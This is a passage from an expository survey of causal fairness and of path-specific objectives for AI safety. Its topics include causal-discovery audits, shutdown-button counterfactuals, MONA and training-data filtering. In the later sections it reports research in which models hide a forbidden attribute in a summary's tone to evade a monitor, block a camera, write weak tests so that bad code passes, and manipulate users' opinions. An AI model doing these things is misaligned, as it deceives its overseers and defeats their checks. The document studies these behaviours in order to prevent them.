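When experts can't supply a graph, analysts can use an algorithm to look for one in the data, a process called causal discovery. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) warned that different algorithms give different graphs for the same data, and that slight differences between graphs can greatly change the measured unfairness.

*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compared an expert's causal graph with graphs that four algorithms produced from data on 299 heart-failure patients. Each algorithm found between 6 and 10 of the expert's 27 links. When the researchers replaced the expert's graph with one of the discovered graphs, the estimated direct effect of gender on death changed from −6.9 to +3.2 percentage points, and the indirect effect from −4.5 to +5.0. These reversals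 are weak evidence, because the standard deviations with the expert's graph exceeded 39 points. The change in the variables' roles matters more for an exclusion. All but one of the expert's mediators became common causes in the discovered graph, so a rule that blocked pathways through those variables would have had nothing to block. The expert's graph is also imperfect, since it relied on one person and contained cycles.

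In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, the same team (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as a source of causal graphs. The reference graph, for Alzheimer's disease, had 11 variables and 19 arrows. In it, sex affects the score on a cognitive test only through brain volume, and the effect is negative. The team gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the variables' names and descriptions and asked for the arrows in three ways. They then used each resulting graph to estimate the effect of sex from 100 rows of data.

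| How the graph was obtained | Runs | Runs that found the true pathway | Runs with the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about one pair of variables at a time | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Asking about the effects of one variable at a time | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Asking for whole graphs and merging them | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Four statistical algorithms | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Of the three language-model methods, merging whole graphs gave the most accurate graphs on average, but it got every verdict wrong. Four of its five final graphs had no arrow out of sex, so the estimated effect was exactly zero. Omitting the arrow from sex to brain volume removes the whole effect but hardly lowers an accuracy score, because it is only one of nineteen arrows. In three runs, the arrows out of sex disappeared at a stage where the model had to delete weakly justified arrows. A stronger model might do better, though three of the four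 statistical algorithms also found no pathway.

The fourth statistical algorithm reached the right verdict by luck. It found nine routes from sex to the test score. Ignoring their signs, the strengths of these routes added up to about seven times the true effect, but the positive and negative ones mostly cancelled. It also gave the true pathway the wrong sign. An auditor who wanted only the total effect would have been satisfied, but a designer who used this graph to block one route would have made the wrong correction.

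Another approach is to test fairness under many causal graphs and see how much the result varies. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) resamples the data up to 100 times, runs a discovery algorithm on each sample and collects every graph that fits. For each graph, it tests a classifier for counterfactual fairness and counts how many of its decisions change with the protected attribute.

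In a synthetic example with three variables, the verdict depended heavily on what the analyst assumed in advance. For one classifier, the share of refusals that would have become acceptances was:

- 20.5% on average with no assumptions, with a range from 0 to 60%
- 57.9% when the analyst assumed that the attribute comes before the other two variables
- 0.4% when the analyst ruled out an arrow from the attribute to one of them.

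On COMPAS, the audit assumed that nothing else in the data causes race, age or sex. Under that assumption, changing defendants' race from white to Black flipped between 26.5% and 42.2% of predictions of no reoffending, depending on the classifier. Each figure varied by less than 5 percentage points across causal graphs. On Adult, the audit suggested no discrimination when it made no assumptions, but with great uncertainty. With a similar assumption about the order of the variables, it confidently found discrimination against women.

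A narrow range doesn't mean the graph is well established. On Adult, the added assumption made the verdict more certain even though the graphs differed more from one another. The ranges cover only graphs the algorithm produced, and the method assumes there are no hidden common causes. The range will be narrow and wrong if every graph in the collection is missing the same arrow.

### What data can refute

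Data can sometimes show that a graph is wrong without showing how to repair it. The analyst's original graph implies that S and D are unrelated among houses with the same K. If deliveries trip the sensor, an extra order raises both, so a large survey would refute the graph. But an unmeasured cause that added equally to the orders and the smoke reading would produce the same data, and in that case the analyst's figure of 6 forbidden points would be right. Somebody would have to send extra tins to some houses and watch the sensor to find out which explanation is true.

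Bhadane and colleagues ask what the Berkeley data can refute. If nothing unmeasured influences both department choice and admission, and a department admits men and women at different rates, sex must be affecting its decisions. Equal rates don't prove that sex has no effect, because every decision could still depend on the applicant's sex if the effects cancelled out within each department.

The assumption about unmeasured causes is doubtful as well. The statistician William Kruskal objected to the original Berkeley study because something like an applicant's home state might influence both department choice and admission. Bhadane and colleagues allow for such causes and apply a test from the theory of instrumental variables. Suppose that sex has no direct effect on admission and shares no hidden cause with department choice or admission. Then for any department,

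share of men who apply there and get in + share of women who apply there and don't ≤ 100%.

The same must hold with the sexes swapped, because without a direct effect, each person would get the same result in that department whichever sex they were. If 80% of men applied to history and got in, while 70% of women applied to history and didn't, then 80% of all people would have to be admissible to history and another 70% inadmissible. That is impossible, so sex must affect admission directly.

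Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of probabilities that fit the figures for Berkeley's six largest departments, and none violated the condition. They conclude that fairness is "undecidable" from these data, because graphs with and without the direct arrow could both have produced them. The test was unlikely to find a violation with applicants spread over six departments, because a department can violate the condition only if its share of all male applicants and its share of all female applicants add up to more than 100%.

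### Limiting what a verdict may claim

A finding that depends on one causal graph can easily be misreported as fact. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three discovery algorithms on the Adult data. One found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect pathways. Another also found the direct arrow from sex but no pathway from race. The third, which allows for hidden common causes, could confirm only a pathway from marital status. An auditor who had seen only the second graph might report that race doesn't affect income, when the analysis showed only that one algorithm found no such pathway among the recorded variables.

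Zanna and colleagues want the authority of a fairness claim to match the evidence for it. They ask analysts to disclose any assumption or omission that could change the conclusion, to keep the claim open to challenges based on other defensible graphs, and to accept "unresolved" as a finding. Institutions should then decide how far to act on the claim based on the evidence and the possible harm. Each claim would come with a "causal card" that records the graphs considered, what they leave out and whether the conclusion is stable across them. Nobody may certify a system as fair on the basis of an audit that found no unfairness with one graph.

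For the basement, such a card would state that the assistant complies only if deliveries don't trip the sensor. An outsider could then check whether they do, provided somebody had thought of the possibility. Zanna and colleagues haven't tested the cards with auditors, and they give no general rule for deciding which alternative graphs are plausible enough to include.

### Does training make the errors worse?

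The missing arrow leaves 3 forbidden points in place even if the assistant's equation is fixed. Training can bring back more, because a learner rewarded for accuracy will use any informative input. Suppose a developer gives the assistant the smoke reading and the corrected records, D − 3K, and trains it to reproduce the old score. If deliveries trip the sensor, the assistant can subtract one input from the other:

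S − (D − 3K) = 5K + T

With the same noise in T as before, guessing "solvents" whenever this difference exceeds 2.5 is wrong in fewer than one in a million houses. In the original house, a guess from smoke alone was wrong 2.3% of the time. The assistant can therefore add back the 6 points that the correction removed, which restores almost all 9 forbidden points. The corrected records make this easier because they let the assistant cancel the random variation in orders.

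The closest evidence comes from research on shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in training but not elsewhere, such as the background of a photograph. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to rely on unknown ones. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) likewise notes that a model may rely more heavily on the remaining shortcuts.

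*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) studies what happens when developers block only some of the shortcuts, and finds a different mechanism. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs using 1 unit of evidence from the animal itself and 2 each from the background and a watermark. If the background misleads and the watermark helps, the total is 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, and the classifier is right. Once training makes it ignore watermarks, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, and it gets these pictures wrong. It relies on the background no more than before, but the watermark no longer cancels out the background's effect. For pictures in which both mislead, the total improves from −3 to −1.

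Alavi proves that in a simple linear model, accuracy on the worst-affected group never falls as developers block more shortcuts, although accuracy on other groups can fall. In simulations, the theory correctly predicted the direction of 99.4% of 19,200 changes in accuracy. Deep networks showed the same pattern on pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, and on altered photographs of birds. An incomplete list of shortcuts to block is therefore still useful, at least in this setting.

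The shortcuts in Alavi's model are independent of one another once the right answer is known, so the learner doesn't shift its reliance. In the house, however, smoke and deliveries both carry information about the same solvents, so a learner that loses one has good reason to use the other more. The amount that training adds to the damage from an incomplete graph therefore depends on whether the open routes carry the same information as the blocked ones.

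A small error in the training data can also make a classifier fail completely on some groups. Developers often teach a classifier to ignore a shortcut by editing the shortcut in the training pictures, but an automatic editor sometimes changes the animal by accident and keeps the old label. In one of Alavi's simulations with otherwise perfect data, a single such edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero after 873 training steps. To fit that example along with the others, the classifier had to disregard the animal and use only the unblocked shortcuts. Penalising large weights made the classifier more robust to such mistakes.

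Alavi's remedy is to search for routes that the trained model actually uses. A program proposes edits, measures how much each one changes the model's output, and retrains the model to ignore edits that have a large effect. With automatically generated edits, this improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks. The guarantee covers only the kinds of edit that the program proposed, so any route that both the designer and the program miss stays open.

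## Can an agent be trained to ignore what its actions achieve through a forbidden pathway?

So far the forbidden pathway has run from a fact to a system's output. An agent that earns rewards can also misuse a fact by changing it. Suppose the household assistant picks a video for the owner each evening and scores points for what he enjoys and what he buys. A cookery video earns 2 points. A video about restoring furniture earns 1, but it leads him to take up the hobby and store solvents, which earns 3 more points in commission. An assistant that maximises its score will show the restoration video, for a total of 4 points.

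The owner objects to the assistant filling his basement to earn more commission, though he may not mind it earning commission on solvents he would have bought anyway. The forbidden pathway now starts at the assistant's action, A, and runs through the contents of the basement, K, to the score, U (A → K → U). To block it, we score each action as if the basement held what it would have held after the cookery video. The cookery video still gets 2 points, and the restoration video now gets 1. The assistant may know exactly what is in the basement, but it no longer has a reason to change the contents.

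### When does an agent have a reason to control a variable?

*Agent Incentives* gives a test. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, there is some alternative action a for which

E[U(X(a))] ≠ E[U],

where both averages take into account what the agent has observed. On the left, X responds as if the agent had chosen a, while everything else responds to its actual choice. In the house, the optimal policy is to show the restoration video, for 4 points. If the basement responded as it would to the cookery video, the same choice would earn 1 point. The assistant therefore has an instrumental control incentive on K, and the 3-point difference is a natural indirect effect of its action.

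A causal graph permits this incentive exactly when a directed path leads from the action through X to the reward. The agent must be able to influence X, not just benefit from a change in it. A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but, as Carey and colleagues point out, it may have no way to cause that. This incentive concerns what an agent tries to change, unlike a response incentive, which concerns what it reacts to.

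Carey and colleagues apply the idea to a program that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. Posts influence the user's opinions and opinions influence clicks, so the program has an incentive to change opinions, perhaps by making people more emotional and therefore more predictable. The researchers suggest rewarding the program instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The program can still change the user's opinions, but doing so no longer increases its reward.

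Koen Holtman, who designs safety mechanisms for advanced AI, gives an example in a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021). A program suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one he doesn't click. He clicks on a post about cats half the time. He clicks on a first post about pandas only 40% of the time, but if he reads it, he becomes so fond of pandas that he clicks on every panda post after it. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so an ordinary program shows pandas. The redesigned program uses a model of the user's original opinions, which predicts only 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it shows cats.

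The redesign depends on a model that hasn't learned from changed opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest training it on users who have each seen only one post. Holtman notes that this would leave far less training data. He also points out that if every available post changes people's opinions, the program will change them whatever its incentives.

### Ignoring one channel

In an earlier proposal, from 2016, Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah gave a rule for maximising reward while ignoring any effect through a protected variable B, such as a shutdown button. Let d be the agent's usual policy, which may be random. To evaluate an alternative policy d′, the rule draws B as it would turn out under d, draws the action from d′, and calculates the average reward if B and the action were set to those values. The policy d is acceptable if no d′ does better by this measure.

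An example is a game with ten turns. On each turn the agent can make a paperclip, press its own shutdown button, destroy the button, or shut down for the rest of the game. Once there are eight paperclips, a person presses the button if it still exists. If nobody ever presses the button, the agent scores a point for each paperclip. Otherwise it scores a point for each turn it spends shut down. An ordinary maximiser can score 9 by spending one turn destroying or pressing the button.

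Under Taylor and Olah's rule, the agent treats the probability that the button gets pressed, p, as given, so interfering with the button only wastes a turn. It compares two plans:

- Make paperclips until somebody presses the button, then shut down. This is worth 10(1 − p) + 2p.
- Shut down immediately. This is worth 10p.

If the agent always makes paperclips, p is 1 and shutting down looks better, but if it always shuts down, p is 0 and making paperclips looks better. The only consistent policy is to make paperclips with probability 5/9. The agent calculates that this policy is worth about 5.6 points, but it earns only 1.1, because making paperclips earns 2 and shutting down immediately earns nothing. The agent no longer has a reason to tamper with the button, but it plans as if its actions and the button were unconnected.

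The rule can also make an agent disregard useful evidence. Suppose the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then somebody presses the button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 points if the button is pressed and a staple is worth 2 if it isn't. Otherwise, they're worth nothing. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, for an average of 2.5 points. But the rule draws the button's state independently of the coin toss the agent saw, so a paperclip always appears to be worth 1.5 points and a staple 1. The agent therefore makes a paperclip every time and averages 1.5 points.

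Nothing the agent does in this game affects the button, so there was no influence to block. The mistake comes from drawing a fresh value for the button, much as Gong and Zhu's path interventions draw fresh noise. A nested counterfactual would keep the actual result of the coin flip. If the coin landed heads, the button would be pressed whatever the agent made, so the agent would make a paperclip. The difference matters for safety because an agent that follows the rule could see its operators preparing to shut it down and do nothing to get ready.

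Stuart Armstrong's variant, in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, does use such evidence. It sets aside a second, fixed distribution over actions, which the agent doesn't optimise, and uses it to predict B from the evidence so far, e. The agent then chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_b P(b | e) × E[U | a, b, e].

After heads, the button is certain to be pressed under P(b | e), and the agent makes a paperclip. However, the fixed distribution may be a poor guide to what this agent will do. If random actions would never lead anyone to press the button, the agent will be sure that nobody will press it and won't check.

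A comment on the note, written three years later, describes a worse problem, which is that the agent can gain a reason to control the button it was meant to ignore. Suppose the fixed distribution gives the button an even chance of being pressed. The agent buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000 points, and arranges for somebody to press the button unless the ticket wins. If the button stays unpressed, the ticket must have won, so the agent scores at least ½ × 1,000 = 500 points under the formula. In reality, the ticket almost certainly loses and somebody presses the button.

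The loophole exists because the formula conditions on the button instead of intervening on it. Learning that nobody pressed the button is evidence about the lottery, whereas preventing anyone from pressing it would leave the odds at one in a million. Taylor and Olah's rule intervenes on B, so it avoids this loophole.

Another commenter doubted that an agent would keep such a rule if it could rewrite itself. Suppose the agent updates its prediction of the button as evidence comes in. Its current version treats the button as an independent draw from the current prediction, so it would see any later change to that prediction as a mistake. The agent may therefore prefer to replace itself with one that never updates. Yudkowsky was addressing the same difficulty when he asked for an exclusion that a self-modifying AI would choose to keep.

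### Planning in an altered world

Holtman (2021) turns the idea into a general design method in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*. The agent learns a model of the real world, and its designers specify a second model that differs from the first. The agent finds the best action in the second model and performs it in the real world. Holtman uses the method to design an emergency stop button, an interlock that halts an agent before it can rapidly improve itself, and a terminal through which people can correct an agent's goals. With the terminal, the agent plans as if its goals will not change, so it gains nothing in the second model by manipulating the people who might change them.

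Holtman uses causal models as specifications for agents, not as theories about the world, so an observation that contradicts a model doesn't prove it wrong. The model can describe a world that everyone knows to be false. But it still has to be accurate about everything the designers didn't mean to change, or the agent will choose bad actions.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, ask when this treatment is appropriate. They call part of the environment delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if designers can't easily specify a reward for it, perhaps because nobody can say which political views a user ought to hold, or because the agent could tamper with whatever enforces the reward. It is manipulable if deliberate actions can easily cause harm through it.

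Removing an agent's incentive to control something delicate makes the agent safe only if the thing is also stable, meaning that actions not meant to affect it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare something both delicate and stable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. They also say that stability is hard to prove and that earlier proposals relied on it implicitly.

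Their path-specific objective scores each action by the effect it has without passing through the delicate state. Let Z be the delicate state, S the rest of the environment and ā a default action. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

U(a, Z(ā)),

on the assumption that it will follow a given policy afterwards. In the altered graph, no arrow leads from the agent's actions to Z, either directly or through S. By the graphical test, the agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

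The rule we used for the basement is harder to apply when the agent acts repeatedly. In the recommender, a good suggestion makes a user more loyal, loyal users visit more often, and frequent visits change their tastes. Loyalty then has to take its actual value where it affects the reward directly and its default value where it affects tastes. That makes it a recanting witness, and by a criterion that Avin and colleagues proved, no experiments on these variables can determine the effect. Farquhar and colleagues state this criterion backwards but correctly conclude that the effects are generally unidentifiable beyond a single step.

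They therefore propose to calculate the objective in a simulator or to approximate it. A designer can fill in the delicate state in three ways:

| Baseline | Value used for the delicate state | What the designer needs | In the recommender experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | What it would become under a trusted default policy | A good simulator | Users see random topics |
| State | What it usually becomes | A rule for how it normally changes | Each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular with them |
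| Fixed | What it is now | A record of its present value | Tastes stay as they were at the start |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled. None of the values may depend on the action being evaluated, or the incentive would return. They also may not depend on the policy the agent is currently learning, because the usual proofs that training converges would no longer apply. In Taylor and Olah's rule, by contrast, the agent's own policy determines the channel. A poor estimate of Z can still lead to bad decisions, but it doesn't restore the path from the action to Z in the agent's planning model.

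### Two experiments with path-specific objectives

In the first experiment, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short path earns 10 points, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no points but clears the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10 points.

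Farquhar and colleagues treated the person's position as delicate and used the fixed baseline. The new agent calculates the value of the short path as if the person will stay where they are, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path for 1 point. The researchers then made 10% of the agent's actions random. When it pushed the person in by accident, it took the cleared path, which raised its average to 1.43 points. On a corrected score that subtracts 11 points for pushing, this agent averaged 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent.

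The rule works even though the agent sees where the person is and uses that information to choose its actions. The agent has no reason to push anyone into the river or to pull anyone out. Whether its behaviour is good enough depends on what else the designer left out of the reward.

The second experiment used an existing simulation of a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. In each run, 20 small neural networks learned to recommend articles over 2,000 steps. Users became more loyal when they clicked and more interested in whatever they saw. Every ten steps, the program replaced the worst networks with copies of the best. This selection can reward networks that make users more predictable, so Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used to choose which networks to copy. They treated tastes as delicate and loyalty as something the recommender could legitimately build.

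Over 100 random seeds, all three baselines reduced the change in users' tastes, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But tastes still changed, because users in this simulation always grow fonder of what they see. Even random recommendations shifted their tastes somewhat, and an accurate recommender shifts them faster because it shows people the same topics more often. Removing the incentive was not enough to protect users' tastes because the environment isn't stable.

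An older remedy, which moves the recommenders to different groups of users at every step, shows the same thing. At first it slowed the recommenders' learning, which also slowed the change in users' tastes. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and by the end users' tastes had changed more than they would have with no remedy.

### When another variable stands in for the blocked one

*Counterfactual control incentives* objects that a blocked variable may have a close substitute. In its example, a program chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game, and the designers want to sell those players expensive weapons. A player who loses to somebody with a flashy weapon may think the weapon was the reason and buy one. The designers therefore reward the program for the purchases it predicts from the player's original opinion of the weapons.

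This works if the program is choosing between an opponent with a plain longsword and one with a flashy sword that is no better. Both teach the player how to use a sword, and they differ only in how they affect the player's opinion of the weapons. With the original opinion restored, the program predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword either way, so it has no incentive to choose the opponent with the flashy sword.

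Now replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace. Watching the mace in action changes the player's opinion and also teaches them how to use a mace. Let R be 1 if the player has come to overrate the mace and G be 1 if they have learned to use it. If the longsword costs 5 and the mace 20, two formulas fit everything the program has ever seen:

- spending = 5 + 15R
- spending = 5 + 15G

Both formulas fit equally well because R and G are always equal in the data. The counterfactual reward depends on predicted spending for a player with R = 0 and G = 1, a combination the data never contains. The first formula predicts 5, which removes the incentive to push the mace. The second predicts 20, so the program pushes the mace exactly as before, using skill as a proxy for the opinion that the designers blocked.

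More varied data may not help much. Armstrong and Gorman imagine that the only player with R = 0 and G = 1 is an artist who ignores weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The program would then base its treatment of everyone else on one very unusual customer.

Carey and colleagues replied that the absence of an incentive never meant an agent would leave a variable alone, since the agent can still change it as a side effect of pursuing something else. They renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger goes beyond side effects, because when two variables carry the same information, an agent can learn to behave as if deliberately manipulating the blocked one.

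The reply is right about the definition, but Armstrong's point matters more in practice. With the second formula, the program steers players towards the mace because doing so raises its expected profit. The designers' graph shows no path through opinion, but the learned program has found the same profit through skill. Carey and colleagues warned in their original paper that the absence of an incentive means little if other variables can act as proxies. Farquhar and colleagues discuss the problem as a failure of stability, giving the example of a user whose favourite content happens to radicalise them.

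Holtman suggests giving skill the same counterfactual treatment as opinion. The designers could do the same for every other variable that carries the same information, but each addition leaves the program less able to choose opponents for any purpose. At the extreme, he notes, picking opponents at random would be simpler. Armstrong and Gorman prefer counterfactuals about a future random event, since nothing the agent does now can carry information about it. This method works better for a shutdown button wired to a random device than for people's opinions.

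### Removing incentives over everything that comes later

A designer who can't list the delicate variables can instead train the agent to ignore all the later consequences of its actions. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) does this for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, especially hacks that take several steps to set up.

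Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the present reward plus all expected future rewards. MONA maximises only

immediate reward + approval.

Approval is an overseer's estimate, made when the agent acts, of how much the action will help later. An agent can therefore learn to make a useful long-term plan, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

The main theorem follows from the graphical test for instrumental control incentives. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, directed paths lead from an action through every later state to later rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control all those states and rewards. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the present action, so the agent has an incentive to control only the state that the action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval. It may still try to mislead the overseer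 about the present step. The recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks is a special case in which the designers have removed the real reward.

In one experiment, the excluded fact was a loan applicant's nationality. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first rewrote the application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

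With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, and the monitor didn't notice. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, then used the tone to make its decision. The model scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the form. Under MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without that information, and changing the nationality made no difference. The assistant that leaves the hall light on to remind itself about the solvents would be doing the same thing as the ordinary model, and MONA removes the benefit of doing so.

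In a second experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. Ordinary training produced easy tests and bad code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate tests it never saw. In a third experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole while monitored by a camera. Ordinary agents learned to block the camera with a box and push two boxes into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that an ordinary neural-network agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers wanted in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

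### Where approval comes from

These results depend on an overseer who judges plans without seeing how they turn out. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model being trained soon learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries again, because the frozen copy reacted to it. Asking experts to predict the result could fail similarly, because they might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and so unintentionally reward the trick.

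In the house, somebody therefore has to approve a video because it seems a good choice for the owner, not because they expect it to lead to sales. If they reward expected commission, their approval brings back the 3 forbidden points. Much of the exclusion now depends on a person's judgement instead of a causal graph, which helps if the person can recognise a bad plan more easily than the designer can list its pathways.

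Farquhar, Varma and colleagues accept that MONA usually reduces performance. An agent trained with it can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer doesn't understand, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first thought was a blunder. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and suggested better monitoring instead. They prove that MONA would produce an optimal policy if the overseer's foresight were perfect. In the grid experiment, even quite inaccurate foresight could work, but the agent then needed to look more than one step ahead, and looking further ahead also made cheating more likely.

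MONA doesn't stop hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to the tests. It also doesn't guarantee that an agent never carries out a multi-step hack, since the first step may happen to look good on its own. The paper includes a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91, so a longer horizon doesn't always mean a higher reward. This makes it hard to prove that a shorter horizon rules out a particular kind of hack.

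Heath tested using a trained program to supply the approval. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to be good behaviour and how likely it was to be cheating, and the difference between their estimates served as approval. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Most settings were run only once, and the best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. These runs were too short to tell whether the agent would learn the task or start blocking the camera with longer training.

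## Can a pathway be cut by controlling training data and inputs?

A language model learns about the world from its training text and from what it reads in use, such as prompts, search results and emails. Developers control much of both, so they can try to keep a fact from reaching the model. For the household assistant, this means withholding the delivery records.

Filtering the training text removes documents that state a fact. It leaves documents whose content depends on the fact without stating it, and it doesn't affect the inputs the model receives after training.

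### Filtering a subject out of the training text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep language models ignorant of biology that could help somebody make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their filter first flagged every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist that another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones to the training data. The blocklist alone removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. Adding the classifier in the final phase reduced the share removed there to 5.0%.

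The usual test has four answers per question, and always picking the longest scores 46%, so the researchers also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others. In this format the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on subjects outside biology did not appear to fall. They also withstood more than ten times as much retraining on the subject as models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training.

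The filtered models could still use the information when somebody supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues produced 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well with the abstract in the prompt. The researchers point out that a company running its own model could therefore give trusted users a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else. This would keep the causal pathway through training blocked and open the one through the prompt only to trusted users.

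The definition of a path-specific effect replaces the excluded fact with a baseline value, which filtering doesn't quite do. An exact version would train the model on what people would have written if the fact had been different. O'Brien and colleagues tried something close to this by having a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with false information. Mixing in the rewritten documents worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that documents rewritten one at a time didn't form a consistent false account, and that the biological vocabulary helped the models guess. A believable baseline for a whole science would require consistent changes to every document that depends on that science.

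### How precise can a filter be?

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Its general abilities did not drop significantly. When the researchers added a second check, using the classifier that had done best on their synthetic test documents, the resulting filter slightly raised the score on the dangerous questions, perhaps because real documents differ from synthetic ones.

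Filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents can remove more of a subject and less of everything else. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology.

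Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still recognise medical text almost as reliably as an unfiltered model. After training to refuse medical questions, the model with medical tokens blanked out refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more non-medical questions. A system can therefore learn that a subject is off limits without learning the subject itself. But the filtered model couldn't distinguish branches of medicine well, so a developer who wants to forbid questions about infectious diseases and allow those about neurology would need to teach it more about medicine.

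Missed documents are a bigger problem. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep them ignorant of Spanish. Filtering became much less effective once even a small share of the Spanish stories slipped through. A developer can catch more hazardous documents by removing more text, but this also removes many harmless ones. Shilov and colleagues note that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous.

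Their alternative reserves part of the network for the unwanted subject. Stories that the developer has labeled as Spanish change only the reserved part, which the developer deletes after training. Unlabeled Spanish stories also changed mostly the reserved part, so deleting it removed much of what the model had learned from them. In a larger experiment that targeted biology in Wikipedia, the method slowed training on general knowledge by 6%.

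*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds active suppression to filtering. It interleaves ordinary training steps on filtered text with steps that push the model away from medical knowledge. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needs over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Someone still has to collect examples of the excluded subject to train against, much as the filter in the basement needed K to subtract its effects.

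Developers outside research projects also filter training data. OpenAI wrote that it had removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the data for an open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes scrubbing sensitive personal information from all of a model's pretraining data, which is closer to the basement rule. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that no frontier developer had given precise details of what it filtered or how well the filter worked.

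Filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can produce toxic text without precise knowledge. Many exclusions concern a single fact, and ordinary documents can contain plenty of evidence about that fact.

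### Learning a fact that no document states

Suppose no document says that a house has solvents in the basement, but its electricity use gives a weak hint each day. A guess from one day's reading is right 55% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority vote over 1,000 days is right more than 99.9% of the time. A filter that checks one document at a time would not flag any of the readings.

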